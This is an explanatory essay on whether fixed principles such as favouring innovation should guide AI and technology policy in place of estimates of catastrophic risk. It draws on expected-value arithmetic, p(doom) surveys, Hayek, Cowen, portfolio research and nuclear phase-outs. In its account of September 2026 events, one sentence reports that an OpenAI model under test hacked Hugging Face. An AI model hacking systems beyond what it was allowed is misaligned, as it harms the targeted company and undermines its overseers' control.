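# Should general principles such as "innovation is good" guide technology policy in place of estimates of catastrophic risk?

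## Two ways to decide about a new technology

Governments often have to decide whether to permit, slow down or restrict a new technology before anyone knows what it will do. The choice is hardest when the technology may bring large benefits but also has an unknown chance of causing a catastrophe. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the main current example. It could speed up medicine, science and economic growth, but some of the people building it think it could also cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

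Some economists, and some followers of the philosopher Karl Popper, hold that nobody can estimate the chance that a new technology will cause a catastrophe. They conclude that policy should follow a general principle that has worked well in the past, such as favouring innovation. Critics reply that people learned this principle from mistakes they could recover from, and that it gives no guidance where one mistake would be final.

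One way to decide about a new technology is to work out the expected value of each option by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The other is principle-based governance, in which a government adopts a general rule in advance and applies it without estimating the chance of catastrophe in each case.

### The break-even probability

Suppose that a government can only permit a technology or refuse it. If it permits the technology and things go well, society gains a benefit B. If it permits the technology and catastrophe follows, society suffers a loss L. Refusal leaves everything as it was and counts as zero. With p for the probability of catastrophe, the expected value of permission is

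(1 − p) × B − p × L

Permission is the better choice when this sum is above zero. Moving the terms that contain p to one side gives B > p × (B + L), and dividing by B + L gives the break-even condition:

p < B / (B + L)

If L is ten times B, the break-even probability is 1/11, or about 9.1 per cent. If L is 1,000 times B, it falls to 1/1,001, just under 0.1 per cent. If L is a million times B, it is about one in a million.

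Published estimates of catastrophic risk from AI vary enough to lead to different decisions. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which "skeptics" put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and a "concerned" group put it at 25 per cent. It also cites a median estimate of 0.38 per cent for AI-caused extinction by 2100 from superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on short-range, checkable questions.

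| Size of the loss | Break-even p | Sceptics (0.1%) | Superforecasters (0.38%) | Concerned (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 10 × B | about 9.1% | permit | permit | refuse |
| L = 1,000 × B | just under 0.1% | refuse, barely | refuse | refuse |
| L = 1,000,000 × B | about 0.0001% | refuse | refuse | refuse |

If L is ten times B, the decision depends on who is right about p. If L is a million times B, that hardly matters, because even the sceptics' estimate of p is a thousand times too high to permit the technology. People then disagree about the ratio of L to B instead, which is no easier to measure than p. Someone who counts the loss of all future generations will set L enormously high, while someone who expects AI to cure diseases or avert other disasters will set B higher.

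Assigning refusal an expected loss of zero may also make it look safer than it is. If a rival country would build the technology anyway, refusal has its own chance of catastrophe, q, and permission adds an expected loss of (p − q) × L rather than p × L.

The calculation is different for a restriction. One that costs c and lowers the chance of catastrophe by d is worth having when c is less than d × (B + L). If L is 1,000 times B, it is worth giving up about a tenth of the whole benefit to lower the chance by one in ten thousand. The government can do this calculation without knowing p, but it has to estimate d, which is much like estimating p.

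### What kind of number p is

Insurers estimate a driver's risk by counting past accidents among similar drivers, such as those in the same city. Those past cases form the reference class, and the resulting probability is a frequency. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use this example in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay that their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, reissued in autumn 2026. They point out that no reference class exists for extinction through AI. A figure for p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, is therefore a credence, a probability understood as a degree of belief.

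Lohn uses a six-sided die to show that a credence can reflect both randomness and ignorance. The player has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. A third of the visible sides have a star, so 1/3 is a reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling one. But the die could have anywhere from one to four stars. The roll is random, but much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what is on the unseen sides. Lohn argues that for AI, ignorance accounts for more of the uncertainty than randomness does.

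Two experts can therefore give the same estimate of 25 per cent and mean very different things. One may have weighed ample evidence and found that a quarter of it points to catastrophe. The other may have almost no evidence, split one to three, and be ignorant about the remaining 99.6 per cent. Both estimates give the same result in the break-even formula. Defenders of expected value can accept this because the government must choose anyway, and a credence based on little evidence is still the best summary of what it knows. Their opponents think such a credence is a guess that only looks like a measurement.

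The opponents take their terms from the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated risk, which people can express in probabilities, from what is now called Knightian uncertainty, where there is no agreed basis for assigning probabilities. Decision theorists also separate uncertainty from ignorance. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, people face uncertainty when they know the possible outcomes but have no precise probabilities for them, and ignorance when they don't know all the possible outcomes. If Popper's followers are right that nobody can foresee future discoveries, AI policy is made under ignorance, and B and L are unknown as well as p.

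### Rules that leave p out

A government that gives up on estimating p still has to decide about new technologies. It could adopt the innovation principle and favour new technology by default. (The European Union received a specific proposal of the same name in 2013.) The policy analyst Adam Thierer defends a similar rule, permissionless innovation, under which new technologies go ahead by default and governments deal with harms as they appear.

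Other rules that don't use p lead to the opposite decision. Under maximin, a rule from decision theory, the government picks the option with the best worst case. The worst case is a loss of L if it permits the technology and no loss if it refuses, so it refuses, however large the benefit. Under minimax regret, the government picks the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest. That regret is L if it permits the technology and B, the forgone benefit, if it refuses, so it refuses whenever L is larger than B.

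Maximin is too cautious for everyday use. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option that yields 7 or 6 with one that yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because its worst outcome is better, even if the bad case has only one chance in a hundred. Still, the two rules are enough to show that not knowing p does not by itself favour going ahead.

The best-known cautious approach is the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require protective action against serious harm before the harm is scientifically certain. The most cited version, Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), applies where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage". It bars states from using a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

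A stronger wording came out of a January 1998 meeting at the Wingspread Center in Racine, Wisconsin, where about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists set out to define the principle. The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) calls for precautionary measures when an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". It places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". It also requires those who apply the principle to do so openly and democratically and to examine the full range of alternatives, including no action.

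The Rio wording rules out one excuse for delay but leaves governments free to weigh costs, so a minister could endorse it and still calculate expected values. The Wingspread wording covers harms that are neither serious nor irreversible, and it contains no test of cost-effectiveness. Applied to AI, Rio would bar a government from citing scientific doubt as its reason to put off cost-effective safeguards, whereas Wingspread would require the government to take precautions and companies to make the case for their systems. Critics who call the precautionary principle vague or paralysing usually have something like the Wingspread version in mind.

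### Three claims that need separate arguments

People who argue for favouring innovation often treat three claims as one: that estimates of catastrophic risk are unreliable, that general rules work better on average than case-by-case estimates, and that favouring innovation is the right rule. Any one of these could be true even if the other two are false.

A general rule is not reliable just because risk estimates are unreliable. People have to judge a rule by its record in past cases, and somebody has to decide which cases count. If AI is too different from earlier technologies for anyone to estimate a probability from their history, a rule drawn from that history may not apply to AI either.

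A preference for general rules doesn't by itself favor innovation, because supporters of precaution also appeal to history. Regulators long disregarded the danger of substances such as asbestos because scientific proof was lacking, and the proof often came too late to prevent severe damage. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this record as a kind of inductive evidence for changing how governments handle risk. Since history can be used to support either rule, choosing between them requires an argument about which past cases the new technology resembles.

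People in the debate combine the claims in different ways. The economist Tyler Cowen comes close to holding all three in a 2023 essay that argues from radical uncertainty about AI to going ahead with it. Popper's followers start from critical rationalism, the view that knowledge grows by conjecture and criticism and that evidence never proves a theory or makes it probable. This view leaves little room for any probability p. The investor Marc Andreessen barely relies on the argument from ignorance. His 2023 manifesto, which *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) treats as the model text of "accelerationism", rests on the conviction that "everything good is downstream of growth".

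Narayanan and Kapoor accept only part of this. They think estimates of AI extinction are far too unreliable for policy, but they value quantitative forecasting in general and do not conclude that innovation should go unrestricted. Two self-described long-standing proponents of technological progress wrote *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (Breakthrough Journal, November 2026). They also reject such estimates, but still want developers and governments to account for real risks from AI, above all from people who misuse it.

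Oldenburg and Papyshev place the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on the other side. This research organisation expects misaligned superintelligent AI to wipe out humanity and wants governments to halt or strictly control its development. They also include critical AI scholars, who consider surveillance, labour exploitation and bias more urgent than any speculative future. The claim that estimates are unreliable is also disputed. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi calls predictions of smarter-than-human AI by 2030 baseless because nobody can specify how to build it. Häggström (2026) replies in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* that the same reasoning would also support conclusions we should reject.

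### How p(doom) reached the general news

Specialists had argued about this for years before it reached the general public in September 2026. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, and published a post accusing both Anthropic and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives". The post had 164.8 million views within days, according to Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI with human intentions, followed with a post that put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* discussed the two posts alongside events from that summer. In July an OpenAI model being tested had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, and more than 1,300 employees of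 AI companies had signed an open letter supporting international work on ways to pace AI development.

Hubinger was giving a personal view, not a company estimate, and he also called the risk from current models low, as Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* reported. Press coverage repeated the number more reliably than these qualifications. The Irish Times described a forecast running to 2030, though Hubinger had written of a decade.

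Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, explained p(doom) to general readers and reported estimates as high as 99.99 per cent, the figure given by the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton offered 10 to 20 per cent, but said in the same interview that anybody who gives such figures is "just making a wild guess". Scribner also noted that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. In an expected value calculation, p and L have to describe the same event, so a probability that covers every loss of control should not be combined with a loss that assumes everyone is dead.

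On 23 September the columnist Tim Harford wrote in the *Financial Times* that the term was "suddenly mainstream". He compared Hubinger's figure with the results of a project in which AI systems forecast AI disasters. The systems put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5 per cent by 2030 and under 5 per cent by 2050. Extinction would also kill that many people, so its probability over the same years can be no higher. With L at ten times B, a government would refuse the technology if it trusted Hubinger's figure but permit it if it trusted the AI systems' figures to 2050.

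## Why a fixed rule can do better than case-by-case estimates

Supporters of a general rule have to show that a government which judges each technology separately will do worse over many decisions than one which follows a rule, even if its officials are honest and use the best evidence they can get. They don't have to show that Hubinger's figure is too high or that the AI systems' figures are right. Separate judgments could do worse if the officials' errors tend to be in one direction, or if the errors have no consistent direction but are so large that judging does more harm than good.

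### Hayek and the losses nobody sees

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that when people decide each issue on what seem to be its own merits, their errors tend to favour intervention. He called this way of deciding "expediency" and made the argument in the chapter "Principles and Expediency" in the first volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973).

Hayek observes that a society draws on far more knowledge than any one authority could collect. People who are free to use what they know will do things that nobody predicted, and freedom is valuable because it allows such actions. A government that restricts this freedom will therefore rarely know what has been lost, but it will know what it has gained, because it imposed the restriction to get a particular and usually immediate result. For example, a ministry that bans a new chemical can count the poisonings that stop, but not the medicines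 that somebody would have made from the chemical ten years later.

An official who weighs a ban on its merits compares a known gain with the possibility that the ban will prevent something good. The known gain nearly always wins. Each ban looks reasonable, but over hundreds of decisions people lose much of their freedom, though nobody chose that outcome. Hayek concluded that a successful defence of freedom must be "dogmatic and make no concessions to expediency", even where nobody can name a particular harm the restriction would do. In *The Case for Freedom*, an essay on the website of the free-market foundation FEE, he also writes that if people allow freedom only where they already know its effects will be good, they will never get the unforeseen developments that make it worth having.

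Hayek (1971), in *Principles or Expediency?*, an earlier version of the chapter, blames the preference for case-by-case decisions on the economist W. S. Jevons, who declared in 1882 that governments must treat every case on its merits. He thought such decisions also build on one another, because each intervention gets people used to the principle behind it and makes the next one look necessary.

In terms of the break-even condition, p < B / (B + L), Hayek's claim is that officials put B too low. Suppose the true benefit is twice the visible one. If L is ten times the visible benefit, the break-even probability rises from about 9.1 to 16.7 per cent. If L is 1,000 times the visible benefit, it rises from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, which is enough to change a decision based on the sceptics' estimate of 0.1 per cent from a narrow refusal to permission. If L is a million times the visible benefit, doubling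 B changes nobody's decision. An official who accepted Hayek's point could correct B and go on calculating, but nobody knows whether to multiply it by two or by two hundred, and Hayek preferred a firm rule to a correction of unknown size.

This argument still allows some regulation of technology. Hayek makes an exception for enforcing general rules, and calls laissez-faire a rule of thumb that never gave guidance on what governments should do. A safety standard that applies equally to every AI developer might count as a general rule, but an order against one company's model would be harder to defend in Hayek's terms.

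Hayek's claim that officials "always" overrate intervention is also too strong, because it depends on a technology's harm being easier to see than its benefit. Builders could see at once that asbestos resisted fire, but the cancers it caused took decades to appear. Officials who judge such a technology case by case will underestimate the gains from restricting it.

People can accept the argument from human fallibility to rules without sharing Hayek's politics. Crooked Timber's *Consequentialism, compassion and confidence* (2009) suggests, without fully developing the idea, that people who are modest about their ability to predict consequences should follow rules. One of its examples is communism, for which people sacrificed millions of lives to reach a utopia that never came. The example warns against confidence in distant benefits, so the same modesty counts against accepting a danger from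 AI now for the abundance it might bring later.

### Cowen's growth rule

Cowen's book *Stubborn Attachments* (2018) deals with consequences that nobody could work out, even with careful study. It proposes that political choices should maximise the rate of sustainable economic growth, measured by "Wealth Plus", which adds leisure time, household production and environmental amenities to the usual measures of economic output (definition quoted in Schwarz 2019).

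The reasoning about uncertainty comes from an earlier paper, Cowen's *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* (2006), which describes a driver who stops at a traffic light instead of driving through. The stop slightly delays other people, which changes when they conceive children and therefore which children they have. A few generations later the world has different people in it, perhaps including another Hitler. If trivial acts have such large and unpredictable effects, it is hard to see how anyone could choose an act for its consequences.

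The philosopher James Lenman uses the D-Day landings to illustrate the problem. The planners must choose between two beaches and have no military reason to prefer either, but a landing on the first will break a dog's leg. Lenman doubts that the dog's injury gives them much reason to choose the second, given how much else depends on the choice. Cowen replaces the dog with a hundred civilians who will die if the troops land on the first beach. The planners should now obviously choose the second, although they know no more than before about which landing will defeat Hitler. Cowen concludes that ignorance about the long run weakens small reasons but not large ones, so only big goals stand out from the "froth" of uncertainty.

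Growth is a big enough goal because it compounds. In a summary of the book for Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, Cowen calculates that if the United States had grown by one percentage point less each year from 1870 to 1990, it would have ended the period with Mexico's standard of living. If a country's growth rate rises by two percentage points, its income after 55.5 years is three times what it would otherwise have been. Cowen also refuses to give people's well-being less weight merely because they will live later. *Book notes*, mbkamdar's summary of an online version of the book, gives the example of a 5 per cent discount rate, at which one death today counts as much as about 39 billion deaths 500 years from now.

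Cowen argues that growth should be a rule, and not just a heavy weight in each decision, partly because exceptions can look harmless one at a time. If six people in a firing squad shoot an innocent prisoner, no single shooter made a difference, yet all of them did wrong. Similarly, one corrupt act may do a country no measurable damage, but a great many will ruin it.

In *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments* (Conversations with Tyler, 2018), Wiblin objected that someone who judged every act by its consequences, and understood how much growth matters, would choose growth anyway. Cowen agreed that this may well be true. In *Rule Consequentialism Makes Sense After All* (2011), Cowen had already answered the related objection that following rules collapses into judging each act, since breaking a rule sometimes has better consequences. He argued that this objection assumes people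 can choose each act separately, when their real choice may be between rules. Governments are often in that position, since a parliament can pass a statute but can't direct every decision officials make under it.

Cowen places two limits on the rule. First, inviolable human rights should constrain the pursuit of growth, a principle Bryan Caplan quotes from the book in Econlib's *Stubborn Detachments*. Second, growth must be sustainable, so a policy that raises growth for a while and then brings it to zero fails the rule. Cowen told Wiblin that early drafts had much more about existential risk, and that he cut it only because other authors had covered it. He added that if civilised society might well end quite soon, there is no long future in which growth can compound, and the choice is "not about growth maximization".

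In his 2006 paper, Cowen imagines a suicide bomber with a nuclear device in midtown Manhattan. He argues that we should stop the bomber even though the explosion could conceivably lead to disarmament and a better world. Cowen also holds that even slight evidence about a major consequence should count. If the only difference planners know of between two beaches is that beach A would be better in a windstorm, they should choose A, even though a windstorm is unlikely. By the same reasoning, an official with slight but real grounds for thinking that a safeguard lowers the chance of extinction should give those grounds weight. In 2018, Cowen told Wiblin that people should be deeply agnostic about human genetic engineering and probably "more worried than cheering".

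Critics doubt that the rule gives much guidance. The economist Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Book Review* (2019), objects that people mostly don't know which policies produce lasting growth, and mentions a small chance that the Industrial Revolution will eventually make the planet uninhabitable. The Cato Institute's review of *Stubborn Attachments* criticizes Cowen for leaving "sustainability" largely undefined. Caplan thinks the book's principles should lead Cowen to support open borders, which Cowen has little patience for. Cowen concedes part of this, writing in Cato Unbound that economists know fairly well what damages growth but much less about what raises it. Applying the rule to AI depends almost entirely on what "sustainability" means, since an accelerationist and a supporter of a pause could both accept the rule and disagree about whether rapid AI development is sustainable.

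### Equal weighting against the optimisers

Hayek and Cowen rely on reasoning and historical examples. Finance allows a more direct test, because researchers can compare a simple rule with a calculated optimum on the same data.

Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for showing how to choose the mix of investments with the highest expected return for a given level of risk. To use the method, an investor has to estimate the expected return of every asset, how much each one varies, and how each pair moves together. That takes 65 estimates for ten assets and 1,325 for fifty. The simple alternative, known as 1/N, is to divide the money equally among N assets, which requires no estimates.

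DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 14 optimising models with the 1/N rule, which divides money equally among N assets, on seven sets of market data. They fitted each model to past returns and tested it on later ones. No model was consistently better than 1/N. They concluded that errors in the estimates outweighed the gains from optimising.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who studies simple rules of thumb, gives the same explanation in *Risk Savvy*. The Markowitz method is best in a world of known risks, but ten years of share prices is too little data to estimate so many numbers. With fifty funds, an investor would need about 500 years of data before the method could be expected to beat an equal split. According to Gigerenzer, Markowitz split his own retirement savings equally instead of using his method.

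Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the test with data up to 2023. They chose each portfolio using the previous ten years of monthly returns, held it for a month, then chose again. Some of their results are shown below as Sharpe ratios, which divide an investment's return above that of a safe asset by its variability, so higher is better.

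| Assets | Equal weights | Markowitz method with hindsight | Markowitz method using past data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stock market sectors | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| US industries | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| National stock markets | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| US shares grouped by size and value, plus four factors | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.42 |

With hindsight, the Markowitz method easily beats equal weighting in all four rows. When it relies on estimates from past data, it does worse than equal weighting in the first three rows, although only the gap for US industries is statistically clear, and much better in the last. No strategy beat equal weighting in every dataset, but more strategies beat it in particular datasets than in the original study.

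The result is less general than Gigerenzer's account suggests. Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, reports that Kritzman, Page and Turkington blame the result on using short stretches of recent history as forecasts. In February 2009, the previous five years showed a return of −5.66 per cent on large US shares and about 3 per cent on bonds. No sensible investor would have used those figures as a forecast, since anyone who did would hold no shares. Kritzman and colleagues found that optimised portfolios did better than 1/N when they used longer histories, or even rough but plausible guesses. Other researchers reply that many such results come from trying methods until one happens to fit the data. Collins, who had often repeated Gigerenzer's version, decided to stop citing the 500-year figure but still thinks that nobody has clearly shown the complex methods to be better.

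More recent work helps explain when each approach does better. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) finds that leaning towards equal weights is especially valuable over short horizons, where estimates are noisiest, and that optimised weights become more competitive over longer ones. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) cites a proof that as an investor's uncertainty about the probabilities grows without limit, the portfolio that best guards against error approaches equal weighting. It adds that equal weighting (1/N) can beat an estimated optimum and still be far from the true optimum.

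This is good evidence that a crude rule can beat a calculation built on poor estimates, but much weaker evidence for favouring innovation. An investor who splits money equally among ten funds loses at most a tenth of it if one collapses, so 1/N limits the loss from any one fund. A rule of permitting every technology has no such limit. The tests could also miss a rare disaster. Collins points out that an investment strategy of "picking up pennies in front of a steamroller" can earn an excellent Sharpe ratio if the test ends before the large loss occurs.

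### Screening a thousand technologies

The same trade-off between errors and gains appears in technology policy. Suppose a government faces 1,000 new technologies, 10 of which are harmful. An agency could screen them before release, but it would block 30 per cent of the good ones and let through half of the harmful ones. Each good technology released brings a benefit B, each harmful one released causes a loss L, and a blocked technology has no effect.

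Of the 1,000 technologies, 990 are good and 10 are harmful. The agency blocks 297 good ones and 5 harmful ones. Screening therefore gives up 297 × B to avoid 5 × L, and it is worth doing only if L is more than 59.4 times B.

To get the general formula, let q be the share of technologies that are harmful, a the share of good ones that the agency blocks, and m the share of harmful ones that it misses. The average value of a technology is then

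permit everything: (1 − q) × B − q × L

screen: (1 − q) × (1 − a) × B − q × m × L

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves (1 − q) × a × B − q × (1 − m) × L. This is above zero, and permitting everything is better, when

L/B < (1 − q) × a / (q × (1 − m))

With the figures above, the right-hand side is 0.297 / 0.005, or 59.4.

The agency does so badly because harmful technologies are rare. It does better than chance, blocking half of the harmful technologies and only 30 per cent of the good ones. But only 5 of the 302 technologies it blocks, or about 1.7 per cent, are harmful. The table gives the total value of all 1,000 technologies in multiples of B, and adds the option of blocking everything.

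| Loss from one harmful technology | Permit everything | Screen | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × B | 890 | 643 | 0 |
| 50 × B | 490 | 443 | 0 |
| 100 × B | −10 | 193 | 0 |
| 1,000 × B | −9,010 | −4,307 | 0 |

Permitting everything is best until L reaches 59.4 times B. Screening is best from there to about 139 times B. Beyond that, blocking everything is best, because the harm from technologies the agency fails to catch outweighs the benefit of all the good ones. A fixed rule therefore does better than screening at both ends of the range, but the rule is to permit everything when L is low relative to B and to block everything when it is high.

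The threshold of 59.4 is sensitive to the assumptions. If the agency blocked only 10 per cent of good technologies and missed only 10 per cent of harmful ones, the threshold would fall to 11. It would fall to about 12 if the agency kept its original error rates but delayed good technologies instead of blocking them, losing a fifth of B for each. Hayek's unseen benefits favour the fixed rule, because they raise the true value of B and so make a given L a smaller multiple of it.

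The share of harmful technologies matters just as much. If one in a thousand is harmful, the threshold rises to about 599, and if one in twenty is, it drops to 11.4. A government that permits everything because of this calculation is therefore still relying on an estimate, but it makes one for the whole class instead of one for each technology. The single estimate is easier to make if the class is large and its members are alike.

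The rule's advantage is reliable only over many cases. If 1 per cent of technologies are harmful, then among 1,000 independent technologies the number of harmful ones will usually be between 4 and 16, so a government can count on the gains covering the losses if L is small enough. A single technology brings either a gain of B or a loss of L. It is also hard to learn how common harm is from a small number of cases. At the same 1 per cent rate, there is a 37 per cent chance that the first hundred technologies will all be good.

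The losses must also have a known upper limit, or at least an average that can be estimated from experience. Suppose that 999 in every 1,000 harmful technologies each cause a loss of 10 × B, and the remaining one causes a loss of a million times B. The average loss is then about 1,010 × B, far above the threshold. But only one technology in 100,000 causes the larger loss, so a history of 1,000 technologies has a 99 per cent chance of containing none. Officials who studied a history with no such technology would estimate L at 10 × B and wrongly conclude that they should permit everything.

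Finally, the losses have to average out, which they won't if many technologies share a hidden flaw and fail together, as AI products built on the same underlying model might. Gains from good technologies also can't make up for an existential catastrophe, because no one would be left to receive them.

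## What the record of past innovation shows

Whether a fixed rule works better than case-by-case screening depends on how valuable the good technologies are, how many technologies are harmful, and how large the harm can be. Most of the evidence on these questions comes from history, and supporters of innovation think it supports their view.

### The value of innovation

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that companies keep about 2.2 per cent of the value of an innovation over its whole life, and that most of the rest goes to consumers. He used data on American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. A company that finds a cheaper way to make something can keep the saving as extra profit until rivals copy the method and prices fall. Nordhaus estimated that companies keep about 7 per cent of the gain at first, and that this share shrinks by about a fifth each year. In *Schumpeterian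 Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), he extended the work to major industries and again found that producers keep only a tiny fraction.

This gives a rough size for Hayek's unseen benefits relative to innovators' profits. An official who measured the loss from a ban by the profits it destroyed would count about one forty-fifth of the true loss. But Nordhaus's figure shows only how innovators and the rest of society share the benefits of innovation, so estimating the total benefits requires a separate calculation.

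Jones and Summers (2020), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, imagine that a country stops all research for one year and then resumes exactly the same projects. It saves a year's research spending, but it reaches every later level of income a year late. If income per person normally grows by g a year, the country is poorer by g in every future year. With r for the discount rate and x/y for the share of national income spent on research, the benefit of each dollar of research is

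(g / r) / (x / y)

In the United States, output per person grows by 1.8 per cent a year (g), and research spending is 2.7 per cent of GDP (x/y). At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a dollar of research brings $13.30 in benefits. The calculation includes failed projects, because it counts all research spending. Jones and Summers then change one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Benefit per dollar |
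|---|---|
| Baseline | $13.30 |
| Benefits arrive after 10 years | $8.10 |
| Benefits arrive after 20 years | $4.90 |
| Costs include net private investment in equipment and buildings | $5.30 |
| Costs include all growth in capital per person | $4.00 |
| Official statistics understate growth by 0.65 percentage points a year | $18.10 |

Jones and Summers settle on about $5 as a conservative estimate, but this is an average over all research, and a government usually has to decide about one technology. They argue that extra research probably pays well too, partly because nobody is good at predicting which projects will succeed. They cite a study of a venture capital firm in which the scores partners gave start-ups before investing had almost no relation to later returns. That supports a general rule for funding research, but failing to predict which start-ups will make money is different from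 failing to predict which technologies are dangerous.

The formula also treats each year's gain as permanent. It deducts harm that has already reduced national income, but not future harm, such as warming from past emissions. It also leaves out any chance that growth ends in catastrophe.

The 2025 Nobel prize in economics went to three economists who study why growth of this kind exists. Joel Mokyr received half of it for identifying what sustained growth through technological progress requires, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025* (2025). Mokyr asked why the Industrial Revolution did not fade away as earlier bursts of invention had. The Statesman's *Joel Mokyr, Philippe Aghion, and Peter Howitt win 2025 Nobel Prize* (2025) explains that his answer is "useful knowledge", which includes an understanding of why things work. Artisans soon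 run out of improvements unless they know why their recipes work. Growth also needs a society open to new ideas.

Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared half of the 2025 Nobel economics prize for their theory of creative destruction, in which new products drive out old ones. Owners and workers who lose out have a reason to resist, and INOMICS's *Econ Awards* notes that societies must manage these conflicts to avoid stagnation. GDN Online's *Trio win Nobel economics prize for work on ‘creative destruction’* (2025) reports that the Academy also warned that stagnation has been normal for most of history.

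This research offers supporters of an innovation principle a good argument. If growth is recent and established interests will always try to block it, a rule fixed in advance may protect it better than officials who face lobbying over each decision. But under the theory of creative destruction, there can also be too much innovation, since a company may spend heavily on a slightly better product mainly to take a rival's customers. Sustained growth is also only about two centuries old, which is a short record for judging rare disasters.

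### What caution has cost

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan shut down its other nuclear plants as a precaution and burned more fossil fuel, which raised the price of electricity. People used less of it, and more of them died in very cold weather. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, compared the deaths caused by higher prices with those caused by the accident. They estimated that higher prices caused about 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities, which hold 28 per cent of Japan's population. For the accident, they counted 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and none so far directly from radiation, with a projected 130 from radiation in the long run. If the rest of Japan responded as the cities did, higher prices killed more people in four years than the accident did.

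The comparison doesn't settle whether the shutdown was a mistake. Closing the other plants lowered the chance of another accident, and the death toll from Fukushima is only a rough guide to how bad another would be. The evacuation was also a precaution, so one could attribute its 1,232 deaths to caution too.

Germany closed eight of its seventeen reactors within months of Fukushima and set 2022 as the deadline for the rest. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, trained a machine learning model on hourly data to predict each power plant's output with and without the closures. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power, and put the cost at $12 billion a year, over 70 per cent of it from deaths caused by air pollution. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quoted their early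 figure of 1,100 extra deaths a year.

In the journal version, which kept the title, Jarvis (2022) and the same co-authors lowered the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. They still concluded that the closures could be justified only by greatly overestimating the risk or cost of a nuclear accident. Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, estimated that Germany could have avoided 5,800 deaths by keeping its reactors. That is fewer than 500 a year over the dozen years from 2011. The estimates of harm differ a good deal, but all are large.

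A rough calculation shows why the result holds even after such large revisions. Suppose that a major nuclear accident would cost Germany €500 billion. The closures cost €3 billion a year, so they are worth it only if they lower the yearly chance of an accident by at least 0.6 percentage points. The world's reactors have had two accidents on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima in roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the ten reactors Germany had closed by 2017 would have had a combined chance of about 0.1 per cent a year. An accident would have to cost about €3 trillion to justify closing them.

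In a 2015 survey, 81 per cent of Germans nevertheless supported the policy. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, suggests that people notice the danger of a nuclear accident, while nobody can trace a particular death from air pollution to a particular coal plant. Hayek described the same bias, but Deschenes concludes from it that governments should base such decisions on estimates of all the costs and benefits. The case against the German closures depends on an estimate of accident risk, which is possible because reactors have a long operating record. That case therefore only weakly supports a rule that does without such estimates.

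### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a more general argument that too much caution is dangerous. He distinguished anticipation, in which a society tries to predict and prevent dangers, from resilience, in which it waits for harm to appear, learns from it and recovers.

Wildavsky usually preferred resilience because anticipation requires so much knowledge. In an essay for Econlib, he and Adam Wildavsky explain that to anticipate a harm, officials must know what it will be, how probable it is and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience requires general resources such as wealth, knowledge and organisation, which help against dangers that nobody predicted. A hospital, for example, can treat the victims of an accident that no regulator foresaw. Since economic growth supplies these resources, a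 regulation that slows growth can make people less safe even if it removes a real hazard.

The essay supports this with American mortality figures. Deaths from all causes fell from about 1,622 per 100,000 people a year in the early 1900s to 840 in 2003, and deaths from tuberculosis fell from 185 to 0.3. In 1900, 140 of every 1,000 infants died, compared with 7 in 2002. The essay also quotes an estimate that a 15 per cent rise in income protects a 45-year-old factory worker as much as removing every hazard from his workplace would.

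These figures make it hard to believe that modern technology has been bad for human health overall. They are weaker evidence for trial and error, because rich countries also regulate more. Jones and Summers point out that several important gains in life expectancy came from public health measures, including clean water and campaigns against smoking. Scientific research made those measures possible, but governments had to act on it.

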